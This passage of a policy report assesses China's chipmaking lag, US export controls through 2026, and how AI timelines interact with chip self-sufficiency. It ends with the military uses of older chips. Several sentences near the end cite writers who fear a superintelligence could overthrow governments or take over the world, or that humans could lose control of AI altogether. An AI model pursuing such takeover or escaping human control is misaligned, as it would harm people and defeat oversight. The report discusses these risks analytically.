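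China's memory makers are in the best position. Memory is the part of the industry where newcomers have won before, which Shin attributes to its needing the most capital and the least design work. CXMT relies little on EUV, and the DRAM shortage of 2026 is helping it fund its next factories, much as the price floor of 1986 helped Samsung fund its own.

SMIC's position is much worse. It can't buy EUV machines, so China has to build its own, which is the step Gerschenkron's latecomers found hardest and South Korea avoided. SMIC also faces less competition, because its customers have almost no other suppliers. The CIA blamed a similar imbalance between suppliers and customers for some of the Soviet Union's problems. The comparison has limits, because Huawei's phones compete with Apple's and its AI chips with Nvidia's, which gives Huawei strong reasons to press SMIC for better chips.

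The leader, TSMC, hasn't made a mistake that would let others catch up either. Its progress is slowing, but that doesn't count as a mistake. Intel and Samsung have both had trouble with recent processes, which has left TSMC further ahead. Chip stacking doesn't give Huawei a technology window either, because TSMC can use it too.

Entering chipmaking costs more now than it did for the earlier latecomers. A new fab in China cost a little over $1 billion in 2002, about as much as three EUV machines cost now. By 2019 a leading fab cost $10 billion or more. That year, VerWey concluded that China's plans were better funded than any earlier ones but would still not produce an industry able to compete with the leaders in advanced chips. He wrote before most of the restrictions and before China's largest investments, so his forecast is a weak guide to the 2030s.

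### Solar panels, batteries and displays

People who expect China to catch up often point to its other industries. China now makes most of the world's solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and liquid-crystal displays, though it started well behind Japanese, Korean or Western companies in each. These industries show that China can keep investing through years of losses, build factories faster than its rivals and cut costs until competitors leave. The same strengths are helping it in older kinds of chips and in ordinary memory.

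China's success in solar panels and displays is weaker evidence about the leading edge of chipmaking. Chinese companies in those industries could buy foreign production equipment, and the display maker BOE entered liquid-crystal panels in 2003 by buying a Korean company's business. Solar panels and displays also improve more slowly than chips. A solar panel that converts slightly less sunlight than the best one still sells if it's cheap, while a five-year-old AI chip does about a tenth of the work of a new one. Lee and Malerba measure catch-up mainly by market share, and by that measure China has clearly caught up in solar panels, but catching up in chips also depends on how good the product is.

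*Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, contrasted chips with high-speed rail, solar panels and telecoms equipment, where Chinese companies had already won large shares of the world market. CXMT's growth has since weakened that contrast for memory chips.

Aircraft may be a closer comparison for advanced processors. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 after about 15 years of state-backed development, and its engines come from an American-French joint venture. Like an EUV machine, a jet engine depends on materials, suppliers and operating experience that a country can't get by taking one apart.

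## Whether export controls lengthen or shorten the gap

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all caught up in chipmaking using machines they bought abroad. The United States and its allies now refuse to sell China the best of these machines and the best AI chips. Supporters of the controls say they hold China back. Critics such as Jensen Huang reply that the controls push China to build an industry it would otherwise have left to foreign firms.

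### The rules since 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the American rules. These are the main steps so far:

- May 2019: Washington put Huawei on its Entity List, which names companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. In 2020 it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei.
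- 2019: The Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC. It would have been China's first, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), an assessment by Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry.
- October 2022: The United States banned the sale to China of the strongest AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar rules for machines.
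- October 2023: BIS (2023) tightened the 2022 rule, which had let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800, in China. The new rule rated chips by total processing performance and covered both.
- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of HBM and of more kinds of chipmaking machine, including some that foreign companies make.
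- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case, where they had previously presumed a refusal. A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance is below 21,000 (the H200's is about 15,800). An American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the seller must show that the sales won't delay American orders.
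- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and tightened the checks on foundries.

Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China a significant amount of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or less than 1% of the computing power in Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks. These run on the same chips as other AI, so the exemption may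 be hard to police.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are especially likely to be diverted. It added the foundry checks because Huawei had used a front company to get AI chips from TSMC. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless somebody proves otherwise, and the new rule leaves designers from many countries fewer ways to prove that theirs is not.

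Congress is considering a further step, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026). As introduced in April, it would ban the sale of all immersion DUV machines to China and stop companies from repairing machines they have already sold to the Chinese fabs it covers, including SMIC's and Huawei's. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt the same rules, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their exports. The law would expire after five years.

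*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that by early December, members of Congress were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence budget. JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government considers it unacceptable for one partner to interfere in another's trade this way. The bill also has a commercial purpose. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that American toolmakers currently lose sales in China to foreign competitors who face looser rules.

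### Evidence that the controls delay China

Miller thinks blocking the EUV machine delayed China's catch-up. If SMIC had received it in 2019, he argues, the company would probably have bought many more, and Beijing would have put more money into its factories. SMIC would then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Other companies would have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down prices. China has already had that effect in older kinds of chips, for which it could buy machines freely.

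A US government estimate given to Congress in 2025 put Huawei's output of AI chips that year at 200,000. China had legally imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, all weakened versions made for the Chinese market. Huawei had also obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a front company, by Miller's count. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the number at about three million pieces of silicon, with as much computing power as a million H100s. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two pieces, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million chips, or almost four years of Huawei's 2025 output even at the highest public estimate of 400,000. Huawei probably would not have risked ordering through a front company if SMIC could have made that many chips.

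The controls have also raised SMIC's costs by denying it EUV machines. Even American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), which argues that the controls have failed, describes SMIC as pushing ASML's immersion machines beyond what ASML designed them for, often with low and inconsistent yields.

These effects came from controls that leaked badly. RAND lists some of the failures. Chinese companies on the Entity List built bridges to neighbouring buildings that were not on it, to use the advanced machines inside. News of the December 2024 memory rule got out in July, and Chinese firms bought several years' worth of HBM. Huawei's stockpile is only now running out, so the rule is beginning to have its full effect at the end of 2026. American Affairs estimates that SMIC likewise bought enough ASML machines to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month. A ban on new machines would have little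 effect on its output until it reached that level, but a ban on repairs could reduce output much sooner.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, describes a 2024 ring that reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips and sent them to China through Malaysia. James Sanders of CNAS told the site that the United States could reduce chip smuggling to almost nothing if it wanted to, for example by requiring chips that can verify their location. Feith complained in June 2026 that both policy and enforcement had drifted. Strict enforcement might therefore have delayed China more, although it would also have given Chinese firms a stronger reason to replace foreign suppliers.

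The controls on finished chips have had less effect on Chinese AI models. Miller concluded in 2025 that they had not seriously slowed the models' improvement, though they may have made it harder to run the models for millions of users. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also casts doubt on whether controls on chips and hardware alone can keep China from developing advanced AI.

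### Evidence that the controls speed China up

Chinese toolmakers of every kind have had the same problem as the lithography firms. Their machines improve only through use, but fabs that could buy better foreign machines had little reason to use them. A ban on the foreign machines breaks this cycle because the fabs then have to buy Chinese ones and help the toolmakers fix them.

American Affairs argues that the October 2022 rules added "rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts to get into leading fabs. It expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to operate with half its machines made in China, even without government support. One industry insider called the change the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". American Affairs doesn't contradict Miller here, because it is mostly describing the machines that make chips, while Miller is describing the chips.

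Chinese memory makers provide the clearest examples. YMTC has received no American machines or repairs since 2022, and CXMT has been unable to buy American machines since January 2025. Both have kept expanding, and CXMT now gives Chinese toolmakers a place to improve their products. American Affairs expects some of that experience to carry over to processors, which are harder to make. CXMT's revenue rose sevenfold despite the loss of access to American machines, though the memory shortage helped and the company could still buy Japanese machines.

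SMIC's results are harder to interpret. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, SMIC would make about $1.9 billion in profit a year, less than a fifth of what a leading fab costs. Guaranteed demand keeps its existing factories busy, but SMIC still needs the state to pay for much of its growth.

China began funding its chip industry before most of the controls were imposed. The first round of its national chip fund began in 2014, and The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in government support between 2014 and 2030. In late 2025 Beijing also launched a venture fund that aims to mobilise up to a trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other advanced technology, and to invest it over 15 to 20 years. Spending the money well has been harder. The chip fund's third round has paid out slowly because earlier corruption scandals have made officials wary.

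The cooperation around Huawei grew out of the controls. Huawei leads a network of about two thousand companies, including some thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to supply 70% of its own needs across the chip industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that meeting the target by then was not credible for the most advanced processors, though perhaps achievable for older chips and packaging.

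This cooperation is also strained. According to American Affairs, SMIC gave Huawei most of its advanced capacity because the authorities pressed it to. Huawei's companies are hiring engineers away from the rest of the industry, and Huawei is building its own fabs, to which it may move its orders from SMIC. The industry is splitting into two blocs that compete for the same money and staff. That competition could produce better machines or leave China with two incomplete supply chains.

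ASML also warns that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML makes about a fifth of its sales in China, so it has an interest in saying this, but Chinese purchases partly support the claim. Chinese toolmakers have won a much larger share of the home market in etching and deposition than in lithography. The controls gave them a chance in every category, and they have gained fastest where their machines were already close to good enough.

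### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of export controls requires comparing China's current lag with the lag it would have had without them. Nobody can observe the second lag, so every estimate depends on a guess about it.

The simplest guess is that without export controls, SMIC would have stayed about four years behind TSMC, as it was when the controls began. It would then have matched the density of TSMC's 2020 5 nm process in 2024. Huawei's current plans suggest SMIC will reach that density in 2028, so on this guess the controls delayed SMIC by four years.

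SMIC was already falling behind before 2019, when it could still buy every machine except EUV. Its lag grew from one or two years in 2008 to about four in 2019, about a year every four or five years. If that trend had continued, SMIC would have reached 5 nm density in 2025 or 2026. The controls would then have delayed it by two or three years, or less if a phone chip at that density arrives in 2027.

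Even this estimate may exaggerate the delay. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and have had trouble with recent processes, so SMIC would have had to run its factories unusually well to pass them, as it does in Miller's scenario. Without the Huawei ban, Huawei would probably have kept sending its best designs to TSMC, as it did until 2020, and SMIC would have lacked the customer that paid for its 7 nm process. Miller's counterfactual removes only the ban on EUV machines, which held SMIC back, so it still includes the benefit SMIC got from the Huawei ban.

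Comparing parts of the industry removes some of the guesswork about whether export controls delay China. China expanded quickly in older chips, where it could buy the machines it needed, and slowly in advanced processors, where it couldn't. This fits the view that controls cause delay, but older chips are also easier to make, so China would probably have done better in them anyway. The memory maker CXMT and the foundry SMIC are a closer comparison. CXMT faced somewhat weaker restrictions and has grown faster, but memory is also easier for newcomers, and the memory shortage helped CXMT.

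If export controls created the demand for Chinese chips, loosening them should reduce it. After Washington loosened its policy on the H200, Beijing reportedly discouraged state-linked firms from using the chip. This is only one episode, but it suggests that Chinese policy now sustains demand that American policy helped to create, and that loosening the controls will not easily reduce it.

The history before 2019 doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic thinks China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, but American Affairs argues that China did not always pursue it aggressively in chips, because its fabs wanted the best machines and bought them abroad. Each is right about a different group, since the government wanted domestic machines long before 2019, while the fabs mostly began buying them in earnest when the controls left them less choice.

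### A longer lag and an earlier independence

Export controls can slow China's progress in chips while speeding up its toolmaking, because how far a country lags and how much it depends on foreign suppliers can change separately.

The table compares what has happened with what might have happened if China had kept access to foreign machines. The left-hand column is entirely a guess, and the right-hand column relies on forecasts.

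| | Without controls | With controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMIC matches the density of TSMC's 5 nm | 2024–2026 | 2028, on Huawei's plans |
| Lag at that point | 4–6 years | 8 years |
| Machines in new fabs | Mostly foreign | Half Chinese by 2028, as American Affairs expects |
| 5 nm chips from Chinese EUV machines | Later, perhaps never | 2037–2044, by the AI Futures Project's estimates |

On these figures, the controls lengthen the lag by two to four years and make China self-sufficient sooner, but do not clearly help it close the gap sooner. As South Korea showed, a country can catch up without making its own machines if others will sell to it. Having to build its own would get China to the leading edge sooner only if its toolmakers eventually surpassed ASML, or if foreign suppliers were going to cut it off anyway.

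The trade-off between delay and independence also differs by machine. China had no near substitute for EUV machines, so banning them caused a long delay, and replacing them may take until the late 2030s or beyond. Chinese firms already made etching and deposition machines that they could improve within a few years, so banning foreign ones caused a shorter delay, and the foreign suppliers lost customers they may never win back.

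The MATCH Act appears to be written with this in mind. Apart from immersion machines and certain other tools that it names, the bill mainly targets equipment that China doesn't yet make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It would also deny American and allied parts to Chinese toolmakers. Shanghai Aishengna's new immersion machines contain many critical Japanese parts, so an effective ban could slow China's replacement of ASML's machines as well as its chipmaking. The ban would depend on Japan's cooperation or on America's ability to compel it. If Congress passed the bill this month, it would expire at the end of 2031, shortly before 2032, the earliest date the AI Futures Project gives for making 7 nm chips in quantity with Chinese immersion machines.

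People who call the chip lead negligible over decades often cite the acceleration of China's chip industry as evidence that the lag will reach zero within a decade or so. Acceleration supports only the weaker claim that China could become self-sufficient. It could make all the chips it needs in 2040 and still be ten years behind. Because the controls widened the lag, that outcome is now more likely than it would have been if SMIC could buy any machine it wanted.

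But their conclusion could still hold without step 2. Sanders, who supports the controls, thinks China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. Rasser says the controls gain time, and that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely was never realistic. If both are right, the controls will have little effect on whether China can make AI chips in 2050, and their benefits will come mainly between now and the late 2030s. The drawbacks will last longer, because foreign companies lose Chinese customers and the United States gradually loses the ability to threaten a cut-off.

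How much weight to give those earlier years depends mostly on when AI becomes decisive. Someone who expects nothing decisive before 2040 has good reason to want China to keep buying foreign machines, and to think it was a mistake to ban sales of machines that China could soon replace. The EUV ban is easier to defend even on that view, because China was so far from having a substitute that the ban will delay it for many years before leading to independence.

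## When the decisive years come, and whether an early lead lasts

Whether China can make good AI chips in 2040 will matter much less if AI has settled the contest by then. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen, but a short calculation lets people compare their guesses about AI with the forecasts for Chinese chipmaking.

### The odds that AI comes first

Suppose that a decisive advance in AI has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. Let m be the median wait, the number of years after which it is as likely as not to have arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every m years, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. The chance that it arrives within T years is then:

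chance = 1 − 2^(−T/m)

If China closes the chipmaking gap in ten years, the chance that the decisive AI advance comes first is 75% for a median wait of 5 years, 29% for 20 years and 13% for 50 years. If closing the gap takes fifteen years, the chances rise to 88%, 41% and 19%. The AI forecast affects the answer far more than five extra years of Chinese delay, so people who agree on how quickly SMIC will catch up can still disagree about whether its lag matters.

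### What forecasters expect

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier in the year he had said three to five. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

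Other forecasts from the same autumn concern stronger systems. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

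In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which the estimate was a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

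The table treats each forecast as a median, counts m from the end of 2026 and applies the formula with T = 10.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast | m, in years | Chance within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year | 1.7 | 98% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | At most 2.1 | At least 96% |
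| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2–3 years | 2.5 | 94% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | 3–4 | 82–90% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | 14 | 39% |
| Survey of AI experts, 2023 | AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks | 50% by 2047 | 21 | 28% |

The highest percentages are too high. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, Christiano will presumably lower his estimate for 2028, but the formula keeps it at one in three. Anyone unsure about the median wait, m, also has to lower their estimate as years pass without a decisive advance. Equal weight on median waits of 5, 20 and 50 years gives a 39% chance of a decisive advance in the next ten years. If none comes, the five-year median looks much less plausible, and the chance for the following ten years falls to 28%. Uncertainty about AI's timing therefore puts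 more of the risk in the early years, when China is least able to make enough chips of its own.

Forecasters' recent record supports the shorter estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to eighteen. Applying this to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. It is risky to apply a rule based on an 18-month record over a decade, but doing so brings the later end of Hassabis's forecast close to when China might be able to supply itself.

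In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI, and this slower change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. They don't dispute that AI will keep improving quickly. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. On this view, AGI could arrive in two years and still have no decisive effect for twenty. The formula uses the time until the decisive effect, but most of the forecasts in the table give only the time until AGI arrives.

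### From a lead in chips to a lead in AI

A long wait makes the lead negligible, as the 13% might suggest, only if China uses the time to catch up or if being first by a few years turns out not to matter. At SMIC's present pace, the gap in chipmaking doesn't close. If China is still behind when the advance comes, the United States and its allies will have it first, whether that is in 2028 or in 2058.

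This assumes that the country ahead in chips is also ahead in AI, and by a similar margin. So far the margins have been very different. SMIC's latest process is five or six years behind TSMC's, while the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update cited an index that put Chinese models only about four months behind American ones.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that having ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. By that rule, the roughly sevenfold American advantage in installed computing power should give a lead of 10 to 20 months. If China had only the chips Huawei makes, its disadvantage would be about 26-fold, and it would trail by 17 to 34 months. A country with half to two-thirds of its rival's computing power would trail by four months.

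Imported chips account for part of the difference. Alexander wrote in 2025 that Chinese labs trained their best-known models mostly on stockpiled or smuggled American chips. He found no good evidence that Chinese labs get more out of each chip than American labs do, and he attributed most claims that they do to bad chip accounting.

Chinese companies can also concentrate the computing power they have. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who worked on computing power at RAND, compares it to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make many of them or try out many designs. Heim made the comparison in 2025 to explain why he expected Chinese models to match American ones that year despite the controls.

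Suppose an American company has 20 units of computing power and uses one to train its best model. A Chinese company with two units can do a training run of the same size. Its model may be just as good, but it has one unit left for experiments and customers, while the American company has 19.

The third reason is that ideas spread. Alexander thinks each country quickly learns or steals most of the other's advances, so neither keeps an advantage in methods for long. Distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers, is cheap because the follower only has to reproduce an existing result. But it keeps the follower a few months behind, because the rival's model has to exist before anyone can copy it.

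### Running AI takes more chips than training it

A company trains each model once, but the cost of running it grows with every user and task. Heim describes AI systems as virtual employees. He estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, so it could employ about ten times as many of them in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. He thinks this capacity is America's real advantage, and that Washington worries too much about whose model scores best.

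In his March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point by roughly equating chips with workers. By some estimates, one Nvidia H100 chip does about as many operations a second as a human brain. If one chip could do the work of one office worker, it would earn back its price within a couple of months. The brain estimates are very uncertain, but at one chip per worker, Nvidia's 2026 output would equal 23 million extra workers and Huawei's 880,000.

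Computing power already limits AI companies. Dylan Patel calculated that if Anthropic added $60 billion of annual revenue, it would need about four more gigawatts of chips just to serve its customers. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have ten gigawatts each by the end of 2027, up from about two each in early 2026, and Chinese labs to add capacity far more slowly. In April, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck on the way to AGI, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper.

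Dylan Patel concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models should start to widen. In March he thought the newest American models had already widened it a little, but the four-month figure from mid-2026 did not yet show this.

China could close the gap in models overnight by stealing one. A trained model is a file, and a spy can copy a file much more easily than a chip factory. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have secured their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could then no longer risk slowing down, even if their own systems were going wrong. But China would have to run the stolen model on its own chips, so it would have far fewer copies at work than the American companies.

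### How soon export controls affect AI

A ban on selling chips affects AI fastest. A company needs perhaps six to twelve months to buy and install chips and another six to eighteen to develop a model with them, so a new ban would affect Chinese models after one to two and a half years. Before then, it would limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve.

A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to affect AI because there are more stages in between. A Chinese fab started now would need two to three years, or a little more, to reach full output. AI companies would then have to install its chips and train models on them, so a new ban would affect Chinese AI after three to six years. Bans on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software fall somewhere in between. Stockpiling lengthens all of these delays. Huawei's stockpile of memory, for example, has lasted about two years.

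A control can affect who gets a decisive advance first only if the advance comes after the control starts to work and before China can replace the banned product. If the control starts to work after a years and China has a substitute after b years, the chance that the advance falls between the two is:

chance = 2^(−a/m) − 2^(−b/m)

The table applies this to three controls. It assumes that China will have enough AI chips of its own and enough good immersion machines by about the end of 2035, and commercial EUV machines by about 2039, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimates.

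| Control | Works from | Until | m = 2.5 | m = 5 | m = 20 | m = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV ban, in force since 2019 | now | 2039 | 97% | 84% | 36% | 16% |
| A new ban on AI chip sales | end of 2028 | 2035 | 49% | 47% | 20% | 9% |
| A new ban on immersion machines | end of 2030 | 2035 | 25% | 29% | 14% | 6% |

On these dates, a new ban on immersion machines never has more than a 29% chance of having an effect when the advance comes, and it reaches 29% only if the median wait is between four and five years. If the advance comes sooner, the ban hasn't had time to work, and if it comes much later, China has its own machines. A ban on repairs would start to work earlier, which would raise these chances. The EUV ban is more likely to be having an effect because the US and Dutch governments imposed it years ago.

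These percentages describe timing only. A control that is working when the advance comes may still have little influence on the result if China can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. A control can also have effects after it ends, because if China doesn't build a fab in 2031, it will have fewer chips for years afterwards.

### Compounding against diffusion

People who fear a permanent lead expect it to feed on itself, while those who call it negligible expect it to leak away. Both effects fit in one line:

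next year's lead = this year's lead × (1 + r − c)

Here r is the fraction by which a lead compounds each year, and c is the fraction that rivals win back each year by copying. Over four years, a lead of 12 months grows to about 25 months if r is larger than c by 0.2, and shrinks to about 5 months if c is larger by 0.2. Estimates of the American lead in AI models have stayed at a few months since 2025, so compounding and copying seem to have roughly cancelled out.

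An early lead can compound partly through revenue. Dylan Patel says customers spend most of their money on the best models. A company that has one can raise funds and sign long contracts for computing power before its rivals, and early contracts are cheaper. An H100 cost about $1.40 an hour to run over five years, including its purchase price, yet early in 2026 some AI labs agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for two-year-old chips. Companies that had already signed five-year contracts avoided the higher price.

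AI-aided research could make a lead compound much faster. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents are already crucial to AI engineering, and see this as arguably an early stage of such an acceleration.

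Kapoor and colleagues think most tests exaggerate how near this is, because the tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI has improved quickly on those tasks, but the group sees a growing gap between its performance on them and on open-ended ones. In the group's own first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. Those results come from one early round, and the group plans to repeat the tests with better models. Even Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job and that this limits their usefulness.

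The case for diffusion rests on how long it takes to put an invention to use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety concerns. If a country needs 20 years to put a technology to use, cutting that time by 10% saves two years, which is worth more than a one-year lead in inventing it.

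The "fast follow" plan that Alexander attributes to China depends on this arithmetic, because it accepts somewhat weaker models and tries to win by using them more widely. China's weaker AI might run factories, robots and drones while America's smarter AI answered questions in a data centre. Alexander thinks the plan is practical if AI is an ordinary technology but very bad if superintelligence is possible. He argues that China's advantage in robots would look less impressive if American models reached superintelligence first. He takes China's calm about being a year or two behind as a sign that its leaders don't expect superintelligence.

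Gains from AI improving itself could compound quickly inside AI companies, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. An AI company can use its systems in its own research without waiting for hospitals, regulators or small businesses to change, and much of that research consists of writing code that a computer can test. Adoption elsewhere could still take decades. Ten years from now, a country could therefore have a large lead in AI but a small one in national income.

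### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

A short lead is worth more when progress is fast. If AI research speeds up tenfold, a four-month lead covers as much progress as 40 months did before. But a follower that goes through the same steps at the same speed still arrives only four months later.

Chips matter because they determine the follower's speed. The AI Futures Project's model, in which a thousand times as many researchers speed up progress 25-fold, implies that a sevenfold advantage in the number of AI researchers makes research about 2.5 times as fast. If the leader's intelligence explosion takes six months and the follower starts four months later, the follower needs 15 months to make the same progress, and the lag grows from 4 months to 13. If China pooled its chips until the leading American project had only twice as many, the lag would grow to little more than six months.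 Both lags would be shorter if the follower copied the leader's work along the way.

A lag of 13 months still ends unless the leader uses the time to stop the follower from arriving. It might do so by sabotaging the rival's research, or by gaining a military advantage that lets it dictate terms. Some writers think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues collect the doubts:

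- New inventions still have to go through procurement and production, which take longer than a few months.
- The political scientist James Fearon argues that a rival could protect its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.
- Espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

The follower might also act before the leader gains a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think a government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might risk war to prevent this, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But they doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over something as harmless-looking as a data centre. Taiwan adds to the danger because it is already disputed and makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A war there could cause great destruction and eliminate much of the American lead in computing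 power.

Rendall and colleagues most fear that humans will lose control of the AI altogether, in which case neither country wins. Despite their different timelines, Kokotajlo and Erdil both think that if the world will need a treaty to make superintelligence go well, the United States should stop antagonising China now, which is hard to do while using a lead in chips to win outright.

A decisive advance in AI would also make forecasts of chipmaking less reliable. The estimate that China will need until about 2039 to build commercial EUV machines assumes that human engineers repeat ASML's work at roughly ASML's speed. A follower with superintelligence, even a year late, might solve the remaining problems with mirrors and light sources much sooner, although it would still have to build the factories. Meanwhile, the leader would be using its own AI and greater computing power to improve its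 chips, so the gap could widen again. A lead in chips lasts longest if each generation of AI improves the leader's chips and output faster than it helps the follower catch up.

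## Which military uses depend on the newest chips

A five-year lag in chipmaking limits China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), when they want chips from a process less than five years old, or more chips than Chinese fabs can make. Armed forces keep ships and aircraft in service for decades, so the lag may matter less to them than to other chip users, depending on how old the chips in their equipment already are.

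| Use | Typical process, and when TSMC introduced it | Age of the process | Effect of a five-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips inside weapons | 28 nm, 2011 | 12 years (Chinese weapons in 2023) | Almost none |
| Processors in drones and command posts | 7 nm, 2018 | 8 years (2026) | Small, mostly extra power and weight |
| AI data centres | N3P, 2024 | 2 years (Nvidia's Rubin in 2026) | Large, because the chips are weaker and scarcer |

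### Chips inside weapons

Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang military think tank in Beijing, said in 2023 that the PLA's active weapons mostly run on 45 nm and 28 nm chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*. Zhou had a motive to play down American controls, but American weapons also use old chips. Bean and Kuehn write in *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* that some important US weapons contain chips older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console. The Tomahawk missile and the F-16 fighter still use old chips because those chips tolerate heat, pressure and radiation that would ruin commercial ones.

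China now has about half the world's capacity for these older kinds of chips, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, so SMIC's lag does not limit how many missiles the PLA can build. The Pentagon has the harder supply problem because it accounts for only about 1% of world chip demand, by the figures in Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*, and commercial fabs have little reason to keep old production lines open for it.

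Some weapon chips give an army an edge because of the materials they are made from, rather than the size of their transistors. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) credits chips made with unusual materials for letting American forces detect opponents before being detected. Such chips take about a decade to get from invention to production. How well a country does at making them has little to do with how far its foundries are behind TSMC.

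### Drones, sensors and command posts

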